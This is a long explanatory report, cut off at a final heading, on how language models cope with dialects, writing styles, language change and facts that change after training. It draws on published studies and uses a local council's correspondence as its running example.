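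More recent models have been tested differently, on identifying a dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues gave models 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of African American English and asked which of five grammatical features each excerpt contained. Unlike converted exam questions, the excerpts are ordinary conversation between people who know each other.

De Timmerman and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of reported features that were actually there with the share of real features that the model found, and has a maximum of 1. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.84 with the standard instructions and 0.91 with instructions it had written itself. Without reasoning, it scored 0.62 and 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same. The weaker set-ups rarely missed a feature but often reported ones that weren't there.

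The same models rarely used the dialect when asked to continue the conversations. At least one of the five features appeared in 5% to 7.5% of their turns, compared with 14% of the real speakers' turns. Gemini used the fewest features with reasoning switched on, even though reasoning had made it much better at spotting them. A single linguist who isn't a native speaker labelled the excerpts, and nobody measured whether the models understood what the speakers meant.

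It's unclear whether a model should reply in dialect anyway. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues said assistants should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in the atlas, depending on the dialect. A resident who writes "my bin needs emptied" may well find it odd, or even mocking, if the council writes back the same way.

Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on nine national varieties of English, including American, Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine. The models read invented conversations and had to identify the variety or choose the reply that fitted it. The best models averaged only about 70%. Canadian English was especially hard. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised it 33% of the time and called it American almost as often.

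Oh and colleagues argue that a model has to recognise a dialect before it can reliably understand a request, but this is true only for some words. Someone who orders red pants wants trousers in America and underwear in Britain. A clerk can understand "my bin needs emptied" without knowing that the writer is Scottish, so poor recognition of Canadian English doesn't show that Canadians get worse answers.

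Training improves recognition considerably. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on their generated conversations, and its accuracy on short ones rose from about 30% to 90%. On real texts from six of the nine countries, accuracy rose less, from 38.9% to 58.3%, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the generated data.

Training the model to choose a suitable reply also made it 16 to 19.5 points better at naming the dialect in short conversations, but training it to name the dialect made it about 10.6 points worse at choosing replies. A few telltale words may be enough to name a dialect, whereas choosing between similar replies requires closer attention to how the varieties differ. Neither result shows that the training would help with tasks like those in ReDial.

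### Judging the writer

A model might sort a letter correctly and still describe its writer unfairly in a summary for staff. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the output of language models showed little open prejudice against African Americans but strong negative stereotypes about people who wrote in African American English.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, for a similar bias. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a standard German translation that a native speaker had checked. The prompt presented the two versions as the work of different writers, A and B.

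In one task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Five of them described a trait that people associate with dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and five described its opposite. The bias score is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives mean "uneducated" and four of the standard writer's five mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0, the maximum, for "uneducated".

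In the other task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then made a decision about them, such as which one should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which one a stall hiring farmworkers. A decision scored +1 if it fitted the stereotype and −1 if it went against it. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 for the "uneducated" stereotype, so it followed that stereotype in more than 95% of its decisions.

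The passages in each pair had the same content, so the bias can't come from their subject matter. To check whether unusual spelling alone explained it, Bui and colleagues distorted about half of the words in the standard versions. The models were generally more biased against the dialect than against the distorted text.

These scores measure how consistently a model prefers one writer, not how strongly. The model had to choose between two people with almost no other information, so even a slight preference could produce a score near 1 if the model followed it every time. An office that handles letters one at a time doesn't ask a model to choose between writers, and a letter usually contains facts that matter more than its grammar. The results are more relevant to hiring, where an employer compares people and may have writing samples from them.

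Better models may not solve this problem. In the decision task, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons where two models of the same family differed significantly in their bias from dialect text. Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more about the world, including its stereotypes. If so, a model could get better at interpreting dialect while becoming more prejudiced against its speakers.

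Telling the model that someone writes in dialect usually caused more bias than showing it the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite for race, where mentioning it openly caused less bias than showing the dialect. One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid racist statements but pay little attention to regional dialects. A clerk who adds "writes in dialect" to someone's file could therefore do more harm than a letter written in dialect would.

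Zhou and colleagues found that all seven models they tested gave explanations that were easier to read when the question was in African American English. GPT-4 Turbo's readability score rose from 40.5 to 48.5, on a scale where higher means easier. Plain language is good for most readers, so this is only a problem if the explanations also leave things out or are condescending.

### Personal writing styles

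None of these studies tested a model on one real person's letters over time, which would be the most direct way to test the effect of a personal style. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, which used invented writers. They described 100 characters by their jobs and interests, then made 12 versions of each by adding a detail such as age, education or first language. Language models then rewrote test questions in the style of each of the 1,200 versions.

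Truong and colleagues asked for rewrites with correct grammar and common vocabulary, so any differences should come from style. They also had the questions rewritten in plain standard English, the control missing from the rule-based dialect tests. They then used a model to check that each new version still contained the information needed for the answer.

They tested ten open-weight models on questions about conversations, common-sense questions and programming tasks. They report average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points" between the quarter of styles with the best results and the quarter with the worst. These are probably relative differences. In their example, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell by only 5 points on the common-sense questions, from 78% to 73%, and by 6 points on the programming tasks, from 18% to 12%, which is a loss of a third of its right answers.

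Sorting 1,200 styles by their results would produce some gap by chance alone. The gap is more likely to be real if different models do worse with the same styles. They did on the questions about conversations, where the correlation between models was 0.84, and to some extent on the programming tasks (0.44). On the common-sense questions the correlation was 0.07, so much of that gap could be due to chance.

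Models did best with academic or technical language, long sentences and many nouns, and worst with simpler sentences and expressions of doubt. Fourteen characters were in the bottom quarter for most of the models on all three tests. Truong and colleagues had described nine of them as having less than a high-school education and four as elderly.

This shows that models do worse with the style that another model produces when asked to write like an elderly person. It doesn't show that they give worse answers to elderly people, because no elderly people wrote any of the questions, and questions they did write could be easier or harder for models. The same limit applies to the characters whose first language was Chinese or Spanish, since real learners make mistakes that these instructions ruled out.

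An organisation's own jargon is a different problem, because its meaning may appear nowhere in the training text. If staff call a missed collection "a 14B", even a model that handles unusual styles well can't interpret the term unless someone defines it in the prompt.

### Tone and typing in patients' messages

Writing style can matter a great deal when someone asks a model for medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed details of patients' messages that should not affect treatment. They used messages about cancer care and posts from a medical forum on Reddit, and left out cases where the patient's sex was medically relevant. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model then advised on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or receive further resources such as tests.

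The table covers the advice on managing at home. It shows how much each change to the message raised two rates, in percentage points: how often the advice changed, and how often it shifted towards less care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Less care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dramatic, colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
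| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The margins of error are wide, at ±4.7 points for the largest figure, and the 1.0-point figure for typos isn't statistically significant. The result for colourful language is still worrying, because mistakes that left patients with too little care rose by 5.9 points, measured against doctors' judgements.

Some of these changes may alter the medical meaning of a message. "I think I might have had a fever" gives a doctor weaker evidence than "I had a fever", so different advice could be reasonable. Gourabathina and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model, to rewrite the messages in uncertain and colourful language, and the model may have altered some of the facts. The extra spaces are a cleaner test because a program inserted them and they can't make an illness sound milder.

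The changes in style affected women more than men. After the program added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. According to MIT News, these changes also led the models to wrongly advise a higher percentage of women against seeking medical care.

Human doctors may react to tone as well. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians' and models' answers to cases that differ in gender, style or format. Without such a comparison, a change in a model's advice shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that a doctor would have done better. The models that Gourabathina and colleagues tested are several generations old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

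### Models have idiolects too

Many of these tests use a model to imitate dialect speakers, elderly people or anxious patients, but models have recognisable writing habits of their own. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared essays by six models, taken from a 2024 collection, with essays they generated in 2026 by giving six models the same prompts.

Researchers counted the 150 most common words in essays about health misinformation and looked for the pattern that best separated the texts. That pattern divided the 2024 essays from the 2026 essays, although the program had no information about which were newer. The 2024 essays relied on abstract nouns such as "information" and "individuals". The 2026 essays were more direct and argumentative, and used words such as "because", "but" and "not" more often. The one exception in the 2026 group was Mistral Nemo, which came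 out in 2024.

Individual models were also consistent from one run to the next. When Rudnicka and Juzek ran an older Mistral model twice more, the word patterns in the two new sets of essays were almost identical to each other and close to those in the original set.

This matters for the tests because a rewriting model may leave traces of its usual style in every style it is asked to produce. It also matters to an office that uses a model to draft replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 2,550 contractions such as "don't" per million words, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini were much closer, at about 1,090 and 1,240. Upgrading the model without changing the prompt could make the office's replies far more informal, or make hardly any noticeable difference.

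## What happens when the language changes after training?

Even if the same residents keep writing to the council, their language will change. This diachronic change takes three forms. New words appear, as "Covid-19" did in early 2020. Old words gain new meanings. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) gives an example from the early 2020s, "ice" for petrol and diesel cars that block electric charging spots. Words also become more or less common. *Exploring Diachronic and Diatopic Changes in Dialect Continua* (Çelikkol, Körber and Zhao, 2024) describes how "bissel", a dialect word for "a bit", spread through newspapers in Bavaria and then central eastern Germany between 2005 and 2023, while its use in Austria stayed constant.

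A model can easily miss a new meaning of a familiar word. If a resident complains that the charging bay outside the library is "always iced", meaning blocked by a petrol or diesel car, a model that knows only the older meaning might send the letter to the team that grits the roads.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

Researchers can measure the effect of time by training a model on text up to a certain date and testing it on later text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) did this with news articles and summaries of scientific papers. They trained one model on text published up to September 2017. They trained a second model with the same design on the same amount of text, but included some from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted other text from those two years. They needed the second model for comparison because text from some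 months is harder to predict, however recent the training text is.

| Test text | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, model that stopped in 2017 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16.0% |
| Scientific summaries | 21.4 | 23.1 | 7.9% |

A 16% rise means the average (geometric mean) probability of the correct next word fell from about 5.4% to 4.7%. The gap between the models also grew as the test articles got further from 2017.

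The difficulty of predicting words rose fastest for names and numbers, but common nouns caused most of the overall increase because there are so many of them. Difficulty also rose faster for articles about politics and sport than for those about lifestyle.

Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were new or had become at least five times as common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent in the 2018 Skripal poisoning. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, five times its overall figure. But they made up less than 1% of the test text. Even if the up-to-date model predicted them as well as other words, they would explain less than a fifth of the rise on the smaller news collection. An average over all words therefore reflects little of the older model's difficulty with them.

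A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity overall, but its performance declined just as quickly. By late 2019, the smaller, up-to-date model outperformed it. Extra parameters can help a model learn more from its training text, but not words that the text doesn't contain. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so this experiment alone doesn't show that a far larger model would decline as quickly.

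Higher perplexity doesn't always lead to worse answers. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained up to the end of 2009.

### Which tasks age fastest?

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, trained GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on another. For each task, they fitted a line to the loss in performance as the periods moved apart. The slope shows how many points the model lost per step in time:

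| Task | Points lost per step |
| --- | --- |
| Identify a politician's party from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Identify which of three outlets published an article | 5.46 |
| Summarise a news article | 1.38 |
| Identify whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation | 0.96 |
| Predict the star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

The steps vary in length, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They still differ widely, even between two tasks that both use tweets. Models can get worse even faster on other tasks. According to Çelikkol and colleagues, models that predict emojis get worse within a month, while models that write headlines take a few years.

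A model trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about the level of guessing. Changes in language were only part of the reason, because there was also label shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true.

Further training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score only from 48.4 to 50.8, while a model trained on labelled tweets from 2020 scored 78.0. This suggests that a fresh set of correctly sorted letters could help the council more than a model that has only been trained on newer text. The evidence is indirect, though, because GPT-2 was trained on the labelled examples rather than given them in a prompt.

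### What one new word does

Zheng and colleagues collected 2,505 English words and phrases that became popular around 2020 to 2023. They took 100 real sentences that each contained a new word and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services translate them into Chinese. Depending on the system, 34% to 47% of the translations were correct, compared with 67% to 73% when the researchers replaced the new word with a common one that fitted the sentence. The two versions differ in meaning, so these changes aren't flips, but the rest of the sentence was nearly identical.

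Of the three types of new word in one study, old words with new meanings had the lowest perplexity, yet models defined and translated them worst. Perplexity is therefore a poor warning sign for a familiar word used in a new sense, such as "iced". A model can also give a confident wrong definition of a phrase made of familiar words. One model described an "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, but it is a code for telling a bartender that a customer is in danger.

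New words are hard for a model partly because developers fix its list of tokens before training. The model has to process a new word as a string of existing tokens, which may be too short to carry much meaning. In one of Llama's token lists, the tokens in words for new concepts averaged 2.4 characters, compared with 3.2 for old words with new meanings. Longer tokens can also mislead a model. One system translated "doomscrolling", the habit of reading too much bad news online, as something like "doom rolling".

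The model has seen few or no examples of the word or its new meaning in use, and this is a bigger difficulty than the word being split into pieces. Splitting can't be the main problem, because the words with the longest pieces had the worst definitions and translations.

### Tests of 2026 models

The most recent evidence comes from *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which dated 4,271 new Korean words and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. The table shows how often six of the models gave a fully correct definition when given the word alone, and when also given one sentence that used it.

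| Model and cutoff | Older words, alone | Older words, with a sentence | Newer words, alone | Newer words, with a sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 22.1% | 45.2% | 7.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 51.2% | 70.9% | 21.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9% | 71.9% | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | 40.8% | 62.2% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
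| GPT-5.6 Sol (February 2026) | 57.5% | 70.0% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 32.9% | 45.3% | 12.5% | 17.4% |

Only 237 of the words date from 2025 or 2026, so the last three models' figures for newer words are rough. Models can define some words dated after their cutoff because the parts of the word reveal its meaning, or because people were using the word before its earliest recorded date.

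A word that appears shortly before a model's training cutoff may still be too rare for the model to learn. In a closer analysis of five models, Kim and colleagues found that each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, regardless of its overall ability. A later cutoff doesn't guarantee a better vocabulary. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lighter model, did much worse than Gemini 3 Flash even though its cutoff was 14 months later. Web search narrowed the gap between older and newer words but didn't close it.

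Results in Chinese are similar. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could define 4,759 new expressions with thinking switched off. The best, Kimi-K2.5, got 67.7% right and GPT-5.1 got 50.9%.

GPT-5.1 correctly defined 54.9% of the old words with new meanings, but it was right 96.5% of the time when it had to pick which of four sentences used the new meaning. The other three sentences all used the ordinary meaning, so a model could find the odd one out without knowing what the word meant there. *Far Out* (2026) reports a similar gap for Australian and Indian slang, with average accuracies of up to 80% when models chose a slang term from a list but at most 13% when they had to produce it themselves.

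There seems to be no comparable test of 2026 models on new English words. Models usually learn from much more English text, so the Korean and Chinese results may overstate the problem for an English-speaking office.

### Why a definition in the prompt often helps

A model can use information in its prompt without further training. In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, perplexity for new words fell from 695 at their first appearance in an article to 76 at their second, as long as the first was still in the model's context window. Part of this improvement comes from copying, which doesn't require the model to understand the word.

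The results from Kim and colleagues are better evidence of understanding. One sentence of context raised the average share of newer words that the 13 commercial models defined correctly from 11.1% to 31.2%. The models still did not define most of the words correctly, but a single sentence often only hints at a word's meaning, so giving them a definition should help more. Neither experiment tested whether models then used the word correctly in a task such as sorting letters.

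Definitions may work less well when a model already associates a word with something else. Kim and colleagues asked models how new words had been formed, and adding the definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for newer words but only 3.3 for older ones. The study tested word structure, not meaning, but the result still gives the council a reason to rule out the familiar meaning explicitly. A note that "iced" means "blocked by a petrol or diesel car, not frozen" is safer than the definition alone.

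### Young people's slang

A model that misunderstands slang can do more harm when it screens messages for safety. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a shift towards moderating online content with general language models, as Perspective API, a widely used older tool, is being retired.

In *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested how well four models, 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators understood 100 expressions used by people born from 2010 onwards. The study scored each group on identifying what each expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms, and whether it could be harmful.

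| Group | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young people | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

The models did about as well as the adults who would otherwise do the job. The young people's near-perfect scores are less informative, because interpretations young people had approved were also used to mark the models.

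The models saw each expression on its own, which doesn't reflect real moderation well. "Let him cook" can be encouragement or mockery, and only the rest of the conversation shows which. Extra context may help. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GLM-4 showed promise at recognising language that young people consider toxic, especially when given details such as the young person's age and where the remark came from.

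### Old letters, contracts and archives

Language change also causes trouble when a model reads text much older than most of its training data. In British letters from the 1960s, "the Corporation" often meant the town council, and "a billion" usually meant a million million. A contract from that time keeps its original meaning even if its words are now used differently.

Recent text can easily outweigh older usage in training. In the larger news collection that Lazaridou and colleagues used, 2018 and 2019 supplied about a third as much text as the whole period from 1969 to September 2017.

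Luu and colleagues found that models can perform worse on text only a few years older than their training data. A model trained on politicians' tweets from 2020 scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, while one trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4. In classifying scientific terms, a model trained on papers from 2010 to 2016 scored 60.3 on papers from 1980 to 1999. Further training on unlabelled papers from the older period raised this to 63.4, but further training on recent papers raised it to 64.8, so the model evidently benefited from more scientific text, whatever its date.

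Perplexity can reveal that a document is old if its spelling and grammar are unusual. Çelikkol and colleagues describe a study that used perplexity to divide Portuguese from the 12th to the 20th century into three main periods. Perplexity is less likely to flag a familiar word with a forgotten meaning, just as it misses new meanings. An archive can reduce the risk of misreading by including the document's date and place in the prompt, along with a glossary of terms that have changed. None of these studies tested how well that works with a current model.

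### Training on newer text

Developers can update a model by continuing its training on recent text, but the model may then get worse at predicting older text, a problem known as forgetting. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, studied this with 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated it with each later month in turn. In one version, every update used only new pages, while in another, half of the text came from earlier months, a method known as replay.

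The next table compares these with a series of models that the researchers retrained from scratch about every two years. It shows how much higher or lower their perplexity was than that of a single model trained on all the months together. Except in the first row, the test text comes from around the latest date in each model's training data.

| Test text | New pages only | Half new, half old | Retrained every two years |
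| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages from earlier months | +8.5% | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| Web pages from the current month | −1.1% | +0.7% | +3.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.8% |
| Documentation for NumPy (software from 1995) | +7.3% | +3.9% | +0.8% |
| Documentation for PyTorch (software from 2016) | −0.2% | +3.3% | +5.9% |

Replay removed most of the forgetting on general web pages and helped with mathematics, which changes slowly. But it made the model worse on PyTorch, because many of the old pages predated PyTorch. No single mix of old and new text was best for everything.

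Li and colleagues combined replay with adjustments to the model that shrank over the years. The resulting model matched or beat the retrained series on nearly all the study's measures for general web pages, with 2.6 times less computing, but the retrained models kept a small lead on a set of general ability tests.

Updated models also seem to learn about a period from pages written well after it. Performance on Wikipedia text from a given month often peaked years after the model trained on that month's web pages. This may help explain why the models in *KoAGE* did so poorly on words from their own cutoff year.

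Li and colleagues kept the same list of tokens throughout, so a new word was still split into pieces however common it became. They also measured performance mainly by perplexity, so a council that wants to know whether an updated model understands "iced", or still understands "the Corporation", would have to test it on letters that use those words.

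## What happens when the facts change after training?

A rule can change overnight, while new meanings of words take months or years to spread. When the council cuts its deadline for appeals from 28 days to 14, a model trained before the change may still give the old deadline, and its reply will read as fluently as it did when the answer was correct.

### What a cutoff date means

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, but the date can mean different things. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The training data can run later. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its training data runs to July 2025.

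The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *Compare models* and *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), and Google's *Gemini models*.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's everyday model, as of early December 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| OpenAI's most capable model, as of early December 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
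| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some subjects |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 |

As of December 2026, even the latest of these dates is about six months old. Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff was already ten months old when Google last updated the model in November 2025. Unusually, the entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash gives two dates. They are 14 months apart, so the later one alone doesn't tell a user whether the model's knowledge of, say, benefit rules runs to 2026.

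Some developers don't publish a training cutoff date. Alibaba reports none for one of its Qwen3.6 models, so *Re-Search* (2026) lists an outside estimate of December 2024. A stated date can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its official cutoff. This complicates tests of whether a model can predict events it hasn't seen, but it does little harm in office work.

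### Why a model can be older than its date

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. They estimated it for Wikipedia as follows:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and collect the version of each from every month between April 2016 and April 2023.
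2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. Average the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. But RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best matched versions from mid-2019.

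The cause was old copies of Wikipedia text in the training data. Most developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a collection made in 2023 still contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents that Cheng and colleagues found in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still collected Wikipedia text from other sites.

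Removing duplicates from training data can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers trained a model on a version of the Pile without the repeats, the model's effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies of Wikipedia pages from around the web made up a larger share of the training data.

As with new words, few people have written about recent events yet. A benefit threshold that stood for three years may appear in leaflets, forum answers and charity websites, while a new one set two months before the training cutoff may appear on only a handful of pages.

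Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and perplexity is an indirect measure of how a model will answer questions. Most of an article's wording stays the same from one version to the next, so a model can match the 2019 wording best and still give the 2023 answer to a question. Researchers have to ask the model questions to find out which version its answers reflect.

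### The new answer is there, but the old one comes out

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked Meta's Llama 2, which has a training cutoff of September 2022, the test questions and compared its answers with the correct ones for each year. Its answers matched the correct answers for 2019 most closely.

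They then added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five solved examples whose answers were correct for 2022. They did the same for 2021. The table shows the largest Llama 2's F1 scores. F1 here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

| Prompt | Against 2021 answers | Against 2022 answers | Against the best-matching year for each question |
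| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No year given | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Set to 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Set to 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |

Setting the year to 2022 raised the score for that year by 10.2 points, but the score in the last column hardly moved. The examples in the prompt were about other questions, so the prompt can't have taught the model much. It mostly changed which of the answers it had already learned the model gave. Training the model further on 2022 answers raised the score only slightly more, to 27.9.

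The scores are low partly because these facts change unusually often. The test questions averaged about 17 different answers each over the 24 years. That also inflates the figures in the last column, because an answer has many chances to match. Llama 2 is an old model, so the result is better evidence of how the failure works than of how often it happens now.

A model that lacks the current fact may also invent one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 3,511 samples from each of six small open models into categories. In every model, "confabulation" outnumbered stale and obsolete answers combined, by 864 to 355 in Llama 2 7B but only 135 to 127 in Gemma 2 9B. An invented threshold is arguably easier to catch than an old one, because a clerk won't find an official leaflet that confirms it.

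### Replies that mix two years

A model's knowledge doesn't all date from the same year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, with three phrasings for each, and worked out the years for which each answer would have been correct. The models' training data ends in about 2023, but some answers were correct only for earlier years.

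A draft reply to a resident usually contains several facts. It might give this year's income threshold but last year's deadline and the name of a form that no longer exists. Each detail was correct at some point, so the reply looks plausible, and a clerk who confirms the threshold may not check the rest.

### Accuracy on the news, year by year

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the decline over time with a benchmark called Daily Oracle. They used language models to write 31,510 questions from daily news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Each question asks about an event as if it were still to come, such as which player will go on a team's injured list before a certain game. A model may recall the answer if the event happened before its training cutoff, but it has to predict later events.

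The models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions between the beginning and the end of the period. Two of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the true-or-false questions because refusals counted as wrong answers.

Some of the decline may be unrelated to what the models had learned, because most of them also did worse on questions from later years when the prompt contained the article the question was based on. Dai and colleagues think the models' internal representations were out of date, but the later questions could have been harder. Comparing two models on the same questions controls for difficulty. Lazaridou and colleagues made this comparison in their news experiment, and the table shows it for the multiple-choice questions.

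| Year of the event | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) | GPT-4 (cutoff April 2023) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 76.9% | 70.6% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 77.7% | 70.6% | 7.1 |
| 2022 | 74.3% | 66.8% | 7.6 |
| 2023 | 69.4% | 56.4% | 13.0 |
| 2024 | 61.8% | 51.6% | 10.2 |

The gap between GPT-4 and Claude was fairly steady until 2023, when GPT-4's training data ended but Claude's continued. From 2022 to 2023, GPT-4 lost 10.4 points and Claude lost 5.0, so about half of GPT-4's drop is plausibly due to its earlier cutoff. The gap narrowed again in 2024, after Claude's cutoff. The true-or-false questions don't show the same pattern, since Claude's lead on them shrank from 17.7 points in 2022 to 13.8 in 2023.

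Daily Oracle is also easier for models than office work would be. A model can often make a sensible guess about the news from what happened the month before, but it can't work out a new benefit threshold that way.

### Which year is it?

Unless the prompt gives the date, a model has to infer it from its training text. That text has little coverage of the most recent months, so the model will tend to guess a date that is too early.

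Models also give dates that are too early when asked for their own cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares each developer's reported cutoff with the model's own answer and with the dates at which tests detect a change in its knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, nine months before Anthropic's date of January 2025. The three older Claude models in the comparison were off by more than a year and a half. The tests found two changes in Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge, in February 2023 and December 2024. The second is close to Anthropic's date, and the first suggests that the model's knowledge doesn't stop on a single day. It is therefore better to look up a model's cutoff than to ask the model.

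A model can apply a deadline rule correctly and still give the wrong answer if it uses the wrong year. Suppose the council sent a decision on 3 November 2026 and the resident had 14 days to appeal. The deadline was 17 November, so an appeal that arrives on 1 December is two weeks late. If the model uses 2025 as the current year, the decision date is eleven months in the future. Its reply may tell the resident that there is plenty of time, or "correct" the date as a typing error.

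Putting today's date in the prompt is an easy fix for this, but a model could treat a date well after its training as a mistake or a hypothetical. *LLMLagBench* and the OLMo 2 experiment don't show how often that happens, because they tested what models had learned, not how models respond to a date in the prompt. The date can at most indicate that the model's knowledge may be old, and it doesn't supply any of the facts that have changed since training.

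### Code for an earlier version of the software

Software libraries change too, and they usually do so in stages. First the developers of a library mark a function as deprecated, which means that it still works but that people should stop using it. Later they remove it. The Python library pandas, which many offices use to process tables, went through this with the function that adds rows to a table:

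```
letters = letters.append(new_letters)        # deprecated in 2022, removed in 2023
letters = pd.concat([letters, new_letters])  # current form
```

Years of tutorials and forum answers use the first line, so it appears many times in a model's training data. Whether it works depends on the office's version of pandas, which people often leave out of the prompt.

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested how models complete code that needs a function that replaced a deprecated one. All of the models had trouble, and the results depended on the code already in the prompt and on how the library had changed. The prompt's effect is expected, since the models are trained to continue text. If a file uses an old style throughout, the most probable next line is in the old style too.

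Removed functions are probably a smaller problem for the agents of 2026, which can run their code, read the error message and try again. Deprecated functions are harder to catch this way because the code still runs, perhaps with a warning that goes unnoticed. The code then breaks when a library update removes the function, possibly long after the agent wrote it. The worst case is a function that keeps its name but changes its behavior, because the program can then produce wrong figures without any error.

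### Fetching the current facts

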